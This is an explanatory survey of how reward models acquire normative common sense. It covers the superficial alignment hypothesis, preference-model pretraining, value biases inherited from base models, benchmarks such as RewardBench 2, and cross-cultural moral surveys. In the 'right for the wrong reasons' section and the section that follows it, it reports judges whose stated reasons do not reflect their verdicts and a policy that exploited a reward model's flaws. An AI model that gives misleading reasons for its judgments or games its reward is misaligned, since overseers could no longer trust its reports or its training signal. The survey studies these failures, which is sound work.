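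A preference label is a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit. Five thousand labels therefore carry at most 625 bytes, not counting the text of the responses. That is about the size of 100 words of English text, far too little to describe normative common sense from scratch, but it could be plenty for choosing among outlooks a model already represents.

The hypothesis was too vague to test properly until someone defined "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, do this by measuring the length of computer programs. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

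$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

$C$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model, including any training data or extra weights the program needs. If the task is hard without the model and $C$ is small with it, most of the necessary information was already in the model. On some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance, but getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. So the information may be present after pretraining but still take a long program to extract. The tasks were maths, translation and following instructions, and the results may not carry over to values.

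The selection view would be less plausible if accuracy kept rising steeply as labels were added, because that would suggest the model was learning something new from them. Critics cited by Vergara-Browne and colleagues make this objection about other tasks. For moral judgments the evidence is mixed, since a thousandfold increase in data roughly halved Delphi's remaining errors. The view would also be less plausible if small datasets worked equally well on small models, which have learned less from pretraining, but PALMS had its largest effect on the largest model. A more direct test would be to invent a norm that no pretraining text contains and see whether a model generalises it as readily as a real one.

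If the values are already present, it should also be possible to elicit them without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tests this on four open models that had only been pretrained. The algorithm starts with a few random labels on moral questions, then keeps adding and revising labels. It favours sets in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and it penalises contradictions.

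On a sample of about 2,000 judgments from Delphi's Norm Bank, the resulting labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, the method raised accuracy from 65% with simple prompting to 86% for one model, and from 67% to 96% for another. It did much worse at judging which of two situations is more pleasant, where the same two models reached only 60%.

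This is good evidence that pretrained models represent widely shared moral judgments. It is probably weaker than it looks, because both datasets had been public for years and the models may have trained on some of the answers. Human labels still seem to help. On the human-rights audit devised for Delphi, the algorithm's labels were wrong 4.1% of the time, compared with 12% for the same models with simple prompting and 1.3% for Delphi, which had human labels. A method that looks for the most coherent set of answers also can't tell whether a particular community would give different ones.

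### Preference-model pretraining

Another way to make do with few labels is to teach the model what human preferences look like in general before teaching it any specific ones. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from Anthropic, call this preference-model pretraining ("preference model" is their term for a reward model). Training has three stages:

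1. The model learns to predict text, as any language model does.
2. It trains on millions of preference pairs that researchers extract from public websites.
3. It trains on a small set of pairs for the task at hand.

The second stage needs no paid annotators, because people using the websites have already left a record of what they preferred.

| Source | Training pairs | Which text counts as better |
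|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | The answer with the higher score, based on upvotes and on whether the asker accepted it |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The version of a section after an editor reverted suspected vandalism |

Askell and colleagues tested the method on summaries, on a multiple-choice test of factual common sense, and on all five parts of ETHICS. They left out the Reddit forum from which ETHICS takes many of its scenarios, since including it would have made the test too easy. With only 500 pairs in the third stage, the extra pretraining improved accuracy significantly for models with more than about a billion parameters, but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, though less. We'd expect this if the extra pretraining partly substitutes for labels, since a substitute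 helps less when there are more labels.

Votes on programming answers have little to do with whether someone should walk a neighbour's dog, so it is surprising that the training transfers at all. One finding suggests why it does. The researchers got better results when they tagged each text as good or bad and trained the model to tell right tags from wrong ones than when they trained it directly on the rankings. On average, this added 5% to accuracy with 500 pairs and 2% with 5,000. Their explanation is that a detailed ranking of forum posts teaches the model an order it later has to unlearn, whereas a rough distinction between good and bad is easier to adapt.

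They checked this with made-up data by giving 676 symbols an arbitrary ranking, pretraining models on scrambled versions of it, and then teaching them the original. The more scrambled the first ranking, the more examples a model needed to learn the original. With enough scrambling, the pretrained models did worse than a model with no such pretraining. By the same logic, pretraining on one community's votes could slow down learning for a community with very different preferences.

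More recently, WorldPM applies this approach on a larger scale. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a text reward model that Fan and colleagues trained without preference labels, by treating the real continuation of a web page as better than continuations taken from other pages. In *WildReward* (2026), researchers trained reward models on feedback from ordinary users' conversations, and these matched or outperformed conventional models on standard benchmarks. All of these methods reduce labelling, but they also bring in the values of whoever wrote the web pages, cast the votes or had the conversations.

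### Getting more out of each label

Other recent work tries to make better use of a small set of labels. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) leave the language model unchanged and read its internal activity while it processes a response. They use up to 500 labelled pairs to train a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. The probe then labels up to 50,000 more pairs, which they use to train a policy.

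Policies trained this way did better than policies trained directly on the same 500 labels. In two of three settings, another language model also judged them better than policies trained on 50 to 100 times as many human labels. The probe was right only 57% to 62% of the time on one well-known dataset, but the people who labelled that dataset agreed with each other only about 63% of the time. The probe could do better than chance even when it used the internal activity of a very small language model whose own answers were no better than chance when the researchers asked it to judge the responses.

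Galatolo and Beloucif also found a limit to the method when they used PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people of many different backgrounds. Preferred and rejected responses produced distinguishable activity in a model fresh from pretraining, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the version its developer had aligned. They conclude that aligned models are poor judges for people outside the mainstream. If they are right, a team teaching a shared reward model a minority's norms with a few hundred labels may do better to start from the unaligned version.

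*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to build a reward model from about 1,000 labelled pairs. It breaks the base model's internal state into thousands of features, keeps the 256 that best separate good responses from bad ones, and trains a small network to turn these into a score. The network has 130,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 39 million to 108 million for the other reward models tested. SparseRM was the most accurate on a test of truthfulness and beat most of the others on two safety datasets. A base model plausibly represents both topics well already.

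Developers can also choose which pairs to label instead of drawing them at random. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) matched or beat standard datasets with as little as one sixth of the labels. Their new selection methods favour pairs in which one response is predicted to be much better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking people about near-ties instead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a comparison gives about the gap between two scores is proportional to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the predicted chance that the first response wins. This product is 0.25 for a tie but only about 0.045 for a gap of 3. Near-ties are therefore better for measuring scores precisely, while clear contrasts seem better for training a policy.

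Choosing which situations to label improves coverage, because unlabelled situations are easy to collect. A pool of 100,000 will contain about 100 cases of a norm that matters in one situation in 1,000. But the algorithm has to find those cases, and methods that pick the situations the model is uncertain about will miss them if the model is confidently wrong.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

If fine-tuning selects values from the base model, it matters how completely it does so. The strongest evidence that the selection is incomplete comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

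Their approach builds on a method that Christian and others introduced in 2025. The method involves giving a reward model a question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and having it score every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer. This finds the highest-scoring answer without relying on a policy to write it. In the earlier study, the same developer had made two reward models with the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom".

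To find out whether this was a fluke, the researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from lists that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "family" and "friends". For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did and communion words lower, and the pattern reversed for the worst thing.

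The difference was moderate (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Both groups of models included more communion words than agency words in their top ten answers. On average, the Gemma-based models gave five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models gave 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

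The same split appears in the language models underneath, both before and after their makers trained them to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues showed this partly by running the mathematics of RLHF backwards. Under the usual objective, the best policy raises a response's probability in proportion to the exponential of its reward. Given any two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, we can therefore work out the reward that would turn the first into the second:

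$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their order. The researchers weighted the result by how likely the two models were to give each answer, so that nonsense tokens wouldn't dominate. For the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, "Freedom" ranked highest, and only a formatting symbol ranked below "Love". They repeated this for 21 pairs of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

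They then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, with identical settings and data, to see how many preference pairs it would take to remove the gap between them. One dataset supplied sets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs, and another supplied 77,000. In the 77,000-pair run, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed only for roughly the first third of training. The amount of data affected the gap, but the choice of dataset made little difference. About 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to mitigate the gap.

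Reward models built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma. Their gap didn't narrow in the 77,000-pair run and may have widened, and it persisted even with 106,000 pairs. The researchers also examined two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and found a striking gap between the Llama and Gemma versions. That team's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may preserve the base model's values too.

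These experiments rely mainly on one-word answers, although the 2025 study found similar patterns in longer ones. The controlled runs used only small models, with 2 or 3 billion parameters, and tracked just two kinds of value. But even the smallest of these runs used more than 10,000 pairs. A general-purpose dataset of 5,000 pairs is very unlikely to erase differences that persisted through runs many times larger.

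### What a small dataset can fix

Eighty texts shifted GPT-3's answers on terrorism, but tens of thousands of preference pairs weren't enough to make two reward models agree about love and freedom. One likely reason is that the 80 texts were aimed at the behaviour their creators wanted to change, and the preference pairs were not. A side experiment by Christian and colleagues fits this explanation. To test one of their measures, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 360 examples that gave words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy" as the best thing in the world. The model then answered every held-out version of the question with one of those words. Because the held-out questions were nearly identical to the training ones, the experiment shows how easily a developer can change a narrow behaviour, but not how far the change would spread.

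A small dataset is therefore good for correcting faults developers have already found, especially where the base model has the relevant concept. If a reward model gives high scores to a cleaning robot that throws away phones, a few dozen well-chosen pairs may correct it, and the correction may well extend to wallets and keys. The dataset should include exceptions and disguised cases, because LIMA's 13 safety examples didn't prepare the model for them.

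A small dataset is a poor tool for deciding how much one value should count against another. Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake. Both reward models might agree that the phone should stay out of the bin, but they could differ on how to advise someone who has a job offer abroad and an ageing parent at home. A few thousand general-purpose labels would leave much of that weighting to the base model, so choosing a base model is partly a choice of values. Developers should compare several before they collect any labels.

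Testing has the same coverage problem as training. A reward model that always gets the one-in-1,000 norm wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point of average accuracy, and a random test of 1,000 situations has a 37% chance of missing that norm entirely. Developers have to write tests for rare norms on purpose to find such failures, and they depend on other people to notice failures on norms they haven't thought of.

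## How are general-purpose reward models built today, and how general are they?

A few thousand labels can't cover every norm, so developers building general-purpose reward models use other sources of common sense. Some collect millions of judgments that people have already made for other reasons. Others have a language model work out what matters in each case or apply standards that the developers wrote.

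### Fifteen million votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They randomly drew about 15 million pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same question, and labelled the answer with more net votes as preferred. They then used the usual Bradley–Terry loss to train language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters to score answers. They trained each model on each pair at most once.

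They chose Stack Exchange after a trial with several forums. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum and tested it on other people's preferences. The table shows the percentage of pairs it ranked correctly, where guessing would score about 50.

| Source of votes | Chatbot users' choices | Tasks with checkable answers | RewardBench (an older general benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|
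| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Stack Exchange, maths board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |

The model that learned only from votes on maths answers predicted chatbot users' choices as well as the one that learned from the whole network. Wang and colleagues conclude that general human preferences transfer across domains. The result also fits a narrower reading, in which people upvote maths answers that are relevant, complete and clear, qualities that improve most answers to most questions. A model is much less likely to learn tact from votes on proofs. The accuracy was also only 62.9%, about 13 points better than guessing.

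WorldPM uses the crowd as its source of common sense. Its scores reflect what the people who use and vote on these sites liked, and it generalizes those preferences to new cases using what its base model had already learned.

### More votes help with errors but not with taste

Wang and colleagues tracked how the models improved on three types of test as they trained on more pairs, and the results differed sharply.

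In adversarial tests, the worse response is well written but off-topic, incomplete or factually wrong. For models of every size, the loss on these tests fell as a power law, with each doubling of the data cutting it by about the same proportion.

Objective tests, such as maths, coding and science questions, pair a correct response with an incorrect one. The smallest model didn't improve on any of these tests. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest improved on all of them.

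The subjective tests used choices by chatbot users, ratings by trained annotators, and labels from GPT-4. More training data didn't help models of any size on these tests, and sometimes their losses rose. The model with 72 billion parameters did no better than the one with 7 billion. This result matters most for a shared model of common sense, because judging whether someone is rude or considerate is more like the subjective tests than like maths.

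Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. People and AI judges tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. Early in training, WorldPM relied on length even more than the voters did. It matched the voters' choice about 82% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. More training raised the second figure without lowering the first, so the model came to rely less on length. This improvement would then lower its score on a test set whose labels still favour long answers.

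To check this, the researchers measured each response's length and counted its lists, headings and bold passages. They then predicted each label from the differences in WorldPM's scores and in style, using the weights that fitted best. This gives every model the same chance to benefit from the judges' taste in style, so any remaining differences between models should come from content.

With style controlled, the largest model beat the mid-sized one on the human-labelled tests, though it remained slightly behind on GPT-4's labels. Training on more votes still brought no improvement. Controlling for style also made little difference to the trained annotators' test, where more data hadn't helped in the first place. So style explains why the larger model looked no better than the smaller one, but not why millions of extra votes didn't help. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and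 suspect further conflicts between the forum's preferences and the annotators'. Disagreement among the annotators is another possible cause, since no model can predict a choice that splits people evenly.

A second experiment supports the idea of a conflict, because whether training on more votes helped depended on what the grader was looking for. WorldPM chose the best of 256 responses to each prompt, and AI graders rated its choices on two tests. On Arena-Hard, which instructs its grader to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers, the largest model's choices kept improving until it had trained on about 10 million pairs. AlpacaEval only asks its grader which answer people would prefer, and there the choices were best after 0.6 million pairs.

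WorldPM is still useful as a starting point for further training. When fine-tuning the largest model on about 7,000 human-labelled pairs, starting from WorldPM instead of an ordinary language model raised accuracy from 60.8% to 69.3% on one coding test, and from 64.8% to 66.7% at predicting chatbot users' choices. The gains were much smaller with 800,000 labelled pairs. The largest model's results were mixed on safety tests, which are the closest of these tests to normative common sense.

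### Principles for the case at hand

WorldPM outputs a number without giving reasons. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a score.

Suppose DeepSeek-GRM has to score two drafts of a message declining a friend's wedding invitation. It first writes principles for this case, which might include warmth towards the friend and a clear answer about attending. It then critiques the drafts based on these principles and scores each from 1 to 10.

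There is some randomness in how the model generates text, so a second run may produce different principles and different scores. The researchers take advantage of this by running the model $k$ times and adding up the scores for each response $i$:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Adding up the scores from 32 runs gives totals from 32 to 320, which can separate two drafts that would tie in a single run. A second reward model can also rate the judgments, so that only the better half count. Repetition doesn't help an ordinary scalar model, because it gives the same response the same score every time.

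DeepSeek-GRM is trained in two stages. First, language models judge sets of responses in which the best one is already known. The researchers discard the judgments that picked the wrong response, along with cases that were too easy, and fine-tune the model on the rest. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward of +1 when its verdict is right and −1 when it is wrong.

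Nobody labels the principles, so the model learns to write whichever ones lead to the labelled answer. This design relies on the base model for common sense. The base model must already represent the considerations that might matter, and training on the labels teaches it which to bring up. A model trained this way probably also inherits values from its base model.

The evidence that the principles help is fairly good, though the effect is modest. Without them, DeepSeek-GRM's average accuracy on four benchmarks falls from 69.9% to 67.5%. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues had untrained models write their own principles. This raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma from 59.1% to 64.0% on a set of difficult chat examples, but it didn't help GPT-4o. Accuracy rose further when the researchers kept only principles that had led to the right answer, though that improvement is partly circular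 because they needed the right answer to choose the principles.

With 32 runs and the second reward model, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 72.8%, ahead of GPT-4o at 71.3%. A scalar model that the researchers built on the same base averaged 68.6%. It was better than DeepSeek-GRM at recognising correct answers (66.7% against 63.2%) but much worse on a broad test of helpfulness and harmlessness (57.9% against 70.3%).

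### Judging by a written standard

Developers can also write the principles themselves. Anthropic introduced this idea in 2022 as Constitutional AI, in which a short list of principles guides a language model's judgments. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, describes the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A language model compares pairs of responses in place of human annotators, and developers train an ordinary scalar reward model on its preferences. They can also skip the scalar reward model and have the language model score the policy's responses directly.

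A constitution covers everything a system does, while a rubric is a list of criteria for one task or even one prompt. In both cases, the common sense comes from the people who wrote the document and the model that interprets it. A principle such as "be considerate" leaves nearly all of the judgment to the model. A detailed checklist leaves less, but its author has to anticipate more situations.

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured how much trained judges depend on the quality of their rubrics. Each rubric contains yes/no questions and some reasoning about the prompt. They tested two judges on 300 pairs of responses in which the worse response is the more polished one. Each pair had both a good and a bad rubric, as rated by GPT-5.

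| Judge built on | No rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8 billion parameters) | 50.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 61.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |

The gains from good rubrics are probably somewhat inflated, because GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the other one. But bad rubrics led the judges to get cases wrong that they would have got right on their own, which should concern anyone writing a constitution for many systems.

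Kawabata and Sugawara address this by training the judge to assess each rubric first and ignore it if it seems misleading. This raised the Qwen3 judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer general benchmark, from 67.6% to 71.0%. Using rubrics from a model four times as large raised accuracy to 73.9%, even without this training.

Written criteria also let one model apply different standards to different users. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,725 pairs of text, image, video, audio and 3D responses, each with a criterion in ordinary language. The best commercial model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 66.5% of the time when ties were allowed. Models did particularly badly on generated audio, 3D objects and edited images. Three doctoral students in computer science provided the criteria and labels, which is a narrow source for a test of diverse preferences.

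### What "general" means on current benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative of the widely used benchmarks because it also studies what its scores predict. It contains 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In five of its six areas, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. These areas are factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

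The sixth area, called Ties, has questions with several equally good answers. For the prompt "Name a colour of the rainbow", a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. It should also score "red" and "green" about the same, since a strong preference between them would train the policy to favour one arbitrarily.

The best model in Malik and colleagues' results was Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with only 8 billion parameters. It averaged 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%). It scored above 96% on safety and staying on topic but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

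Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, tested newer language models as judges. They used pairs instead of groups of four, so guessing scores 50% and the figures aren't comparable with those above. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

| Judge | RewardBench 2, in pairs | Trained annotators' preferences | Chatbot users' choices | Right verdict, wrong reasons (RewardBench 2) |
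|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 93.1 | 79.9 | 68.7 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 92.6 | 76.0 | 64.7 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0 | 78.1 | 62.7 | 1.7 |
| RRM-32B, a specialised judge | 88.5 | 74.7 | 65.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9 | 74.1 | 65.2 | 20.1 |

Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, predicted chatbot users' choices as well as GPT-5 did and slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro. WorldPM also found that greater capability helps models judge correctness but does little to help them predict subjective preferences.

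These benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model works across different skills, and barely test its grasp of everyday norms. Safety is the only area of RewardBench 2 that is mainly about right conduct, and the benchmark takes a cautious approach wherever users might disagree about what a model should do. *RM-OPD* (2026), a recent method for training generative reward models, combines eight benchmark suites with over 35,000 examples, but they cover only maths, code and safety. A reward model could do very well on all these benchmarks and still give a high score to a robot that dismantles someone's Lego car.

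Two other benchmarks address part of this gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) argues that general benchmarks overlook preferences that depend on the user, and tests reward models on them. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences.

There is also a theoretical limit on how far scalar scores generalise. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that only the differences between scores for the same prompt are sure to be meaningful. A score of 3 for an email may not be comparable to a score of 3 for a recipe, so a developer can't assume that one cut-off will work for both.

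In practice, scores seem to have something like a common scale across prompts. Hasanaliyev and colleagues could predict from the prompt alone what average score a language model would earn. For one reward model, a linear formula explained 46% to 59% of the variation in average scores between prompts.

### Right for the wrong reasons

The last column of the table shows how often a judge's correct verdicts rested on reasons that didn't match a reference explanation. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user writes that they froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and includes a bulleted list of advice, while the other is clinical and tells them to practise more. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easier to scan. A policy trained with this judge might learn to add bullet points to everything instead of being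 sympathetic.

RRM-32B had this problem in more than a third of its correct verdicts on RewardBench 2, and in about 60% of them on the two tests of human preference. The leading commercial models had it much less often. Gemini 3 Pro's figure is probably too favourable, because that model also wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

Training a judge only on whether its verdicts are right can make its reasons worse. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that write their own criteria, compare two responses on each one, and then give an overall verdict. Training that rewarded only the overall verdict raised the judge's accuracy on that verdict from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The judge had apparently learned to choose a winner first and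 fill in the criteria to match. Lai and colleagues found a similar effect in their larger model, whose rate of right verdicts for wrong reasons on RewardBench 2 rose from 20.1% to 29.0%.

Both teams reduced the problem. Lai and colleagues reward a judge only when its verdict and its reasons both match the reference, which lowered the rate to 14.6%. Chen and colleagues reward the judge for matching the evaluations of a separate model, which assesses one criterion at a time and is not given the overall verdict. Together with other changes to training, this raised accuracy on individual criteria to 65.8% and overall accuracy to 76.7%.

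A written critique makes a reward model easier to inspect only if the critique reflects what determined the score. Developers who audit a shared model by reading its critiques need to check this first.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on how developers use the model. The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having them choose among 16 responses to each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide for this use.

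A reward model's benchmark score is a much weaker guide to how well it will work in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same policy, Tulu 3. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from Tulu 3. Both were trained from the same base model, so a difference in later training alone was enough to cause the problem. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts from those used to train the policy.

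If this result holds beyond this one policy, a shared reward model might work well only for models closely related to it, rather than for every system. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. Developers would then share data and methods, but each would train their own reward model.

The original RewardBench was also a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

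Lai and colleagues, for example, used RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B to train separate copies of the same policy. The two reward models have nearly the same accuracy in all three columns of the table, but the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, even though the reward rose in both cases. Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to RRM-32B's unsound reasons, which the policy learned to exploit. That is plausible, but Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may have helped.

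Bad reasoning does not seem to be the whole problem, because judges that reason before answering can train worse policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of creative writing that reason first with judges that only name the better story. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size, but the answer-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one of these, the policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked and then got much worse, ending up below a policy trained by the same kind of judge with no specialised training.

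Reasoning may not be the cause of this result, because the researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently. The final grader was itself an answer-only judge, which could favour policies trained by similar judges, and a limited follow-up with a different grader was inconclusive. We can be more confident that accuracy on a fixed set of responses didn't predict which judge would train the better policy.

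A likely reason is that a policy changes as it trains and soon writes responses unlike any in the benchmark. A reward model that makes rare but easily exploited mistakes can do more damage than one that makes frequent random mistakes. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) proposes replacing fixed test sets with contests between reward models, which might find more of these mistakes. For now, developers have to train their policy with a reward model and have people examine the results to find out whether it works.

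### What the laboratories have disclosed

The clearest disclosure comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which developed WorldPM and tried it in its own RLHF pipeline. The team trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on in-house preference data, one starting from WorldPM and one not, and used them to train a reasoning model, QwQ-32B. With WorldPM, QwQ-32B's score on the team's internal tests rose from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing and from 56.6 to 64.5 for coding, but only from 70.3 to 71.4 for open-ended questions.

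Wang and colleagues also describe how the role of reward models has narrowed. Rules now check maths and code, and systems that look up sources increasingly check facts. Reward models are still essential for judging subjective qualities, and Wang and colleagues think better annotation will help more there than further scaling.

DeepSeek has published the design of DeepSeek-GRM, but Liu and colleagues list its use in reinforcement learning as future work, so the paper doesn't show that DeepSeek's products depend on it. Anthropic's 2022 work established a method for scoring responses against a constitution. None of these publications identifies the reward model behind a current Claude, GPT or Gemini system, so outside researchers can't test whether the most widely used AI systems already share anything like a common-sense reward model.

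## How much of common sense is shared across cultures?

People who call common sense universal may mean that everyone agrees on clear cases, such as that it's inconsiderate to laugh loudly in a library. Or they may mean that everyone holds the same values, such as fairness and loyalty to family, even if they rank them differently. People who deny that it is universal usually mean that some societies approve of what others condemn. All three claims could be partly true, but they have different consequences for a shared reward model. One score suits everyone when people agree on a case. If they rank shared values differently, the model needs an input that specifies whose ranking applies. No single score can be right for two groups when one approves of what the other condemns.

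### Agreement on clear cases

The best evidence on everyday conduct comes from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 15 behaviours, such as singing, arguing and eating, in 10 situations, such as on a bus, in a library and at a funeral. Participants rated a random selection of the 150 combinations from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate).

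People in different societies put the combinations in much the same order, and ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. The researchers also asked whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would object that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. When they split the societies into two halves by moral values, the answers from the two halves correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense. For example, people in both halves regard kissing in a job interview as vulgar and see little sense in reading a newspaper at the cinema.

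This agreement is encouraging for a shared model, but the survey may overstate it. Over half the participants were students and the average age was 27, though students and non-students differed little in their values. The survey also left out some of the most sensitive questions in places where the answers might have been unusual. The Saudi version omitted kissing, and the Kuwaiti version omitted kissing and flirting. And the published analysis covers where people do things but not who does them. Norms about what women may do in public, for instance, could vary much more than norms about eating on a bus.

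### The same values in a different order

*Seven Moral Rules Found All Around the World* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) searches anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for shared views on seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property. The 3,460 paragraphs studied contained 962 observations of whether people considered one of these behaviours good or bad, and in 961 they considered it good. The exception was the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed dominance. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as respecting property.

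The near-perfect count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coders treated the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. They found evidence for an average of only 4.4 of the seven values per society, though this may be because the records are thin. Still, they found no society that considered any of the seven bad, which is evidence against the view that values differ without limit.

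Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly people held each value, but they had the impression that societies ranked values differently, with some putting family before the group and others the group before family. A difference in ranking alone can reverse a preference label. For example, a user might ask whether to recommend a cousin for a job over a better-qualified stranger. One response favors the cousin and scores 3 for family loyalty and 1 for fairness. The other favors the stranger and scores 1 for family loyalty and 3 for fairness. If family loyalty gets 60% of the weight and fairness 40%, the first response wins by 2.2 to 1.8. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. Annotators from two societies with these different weights could agree on every score and still choose opposite responses.

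The largest study of such trade-offs is *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), an online game about a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. Players choose who dies by deciding whether the car stays on course or swerves. The study collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. It estimated how much each of nine factors, such as age and social status, changed a character's chance of being spared, averaging over the other factors. Young characters' chance was 49 percentage points higher than old characters', so players choosing between the two spared the young roughly three times in four.

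Players worldwide strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. To see how countries differed, the researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 players and grouped those with similar preferences. Three clusters emerged:

- A Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
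- A Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The clusters differed mostly in how strongly they held these preferences, so the Eastern cluster's weaker preference for sparing the young doesn't mean that players there preferred to spare the old.

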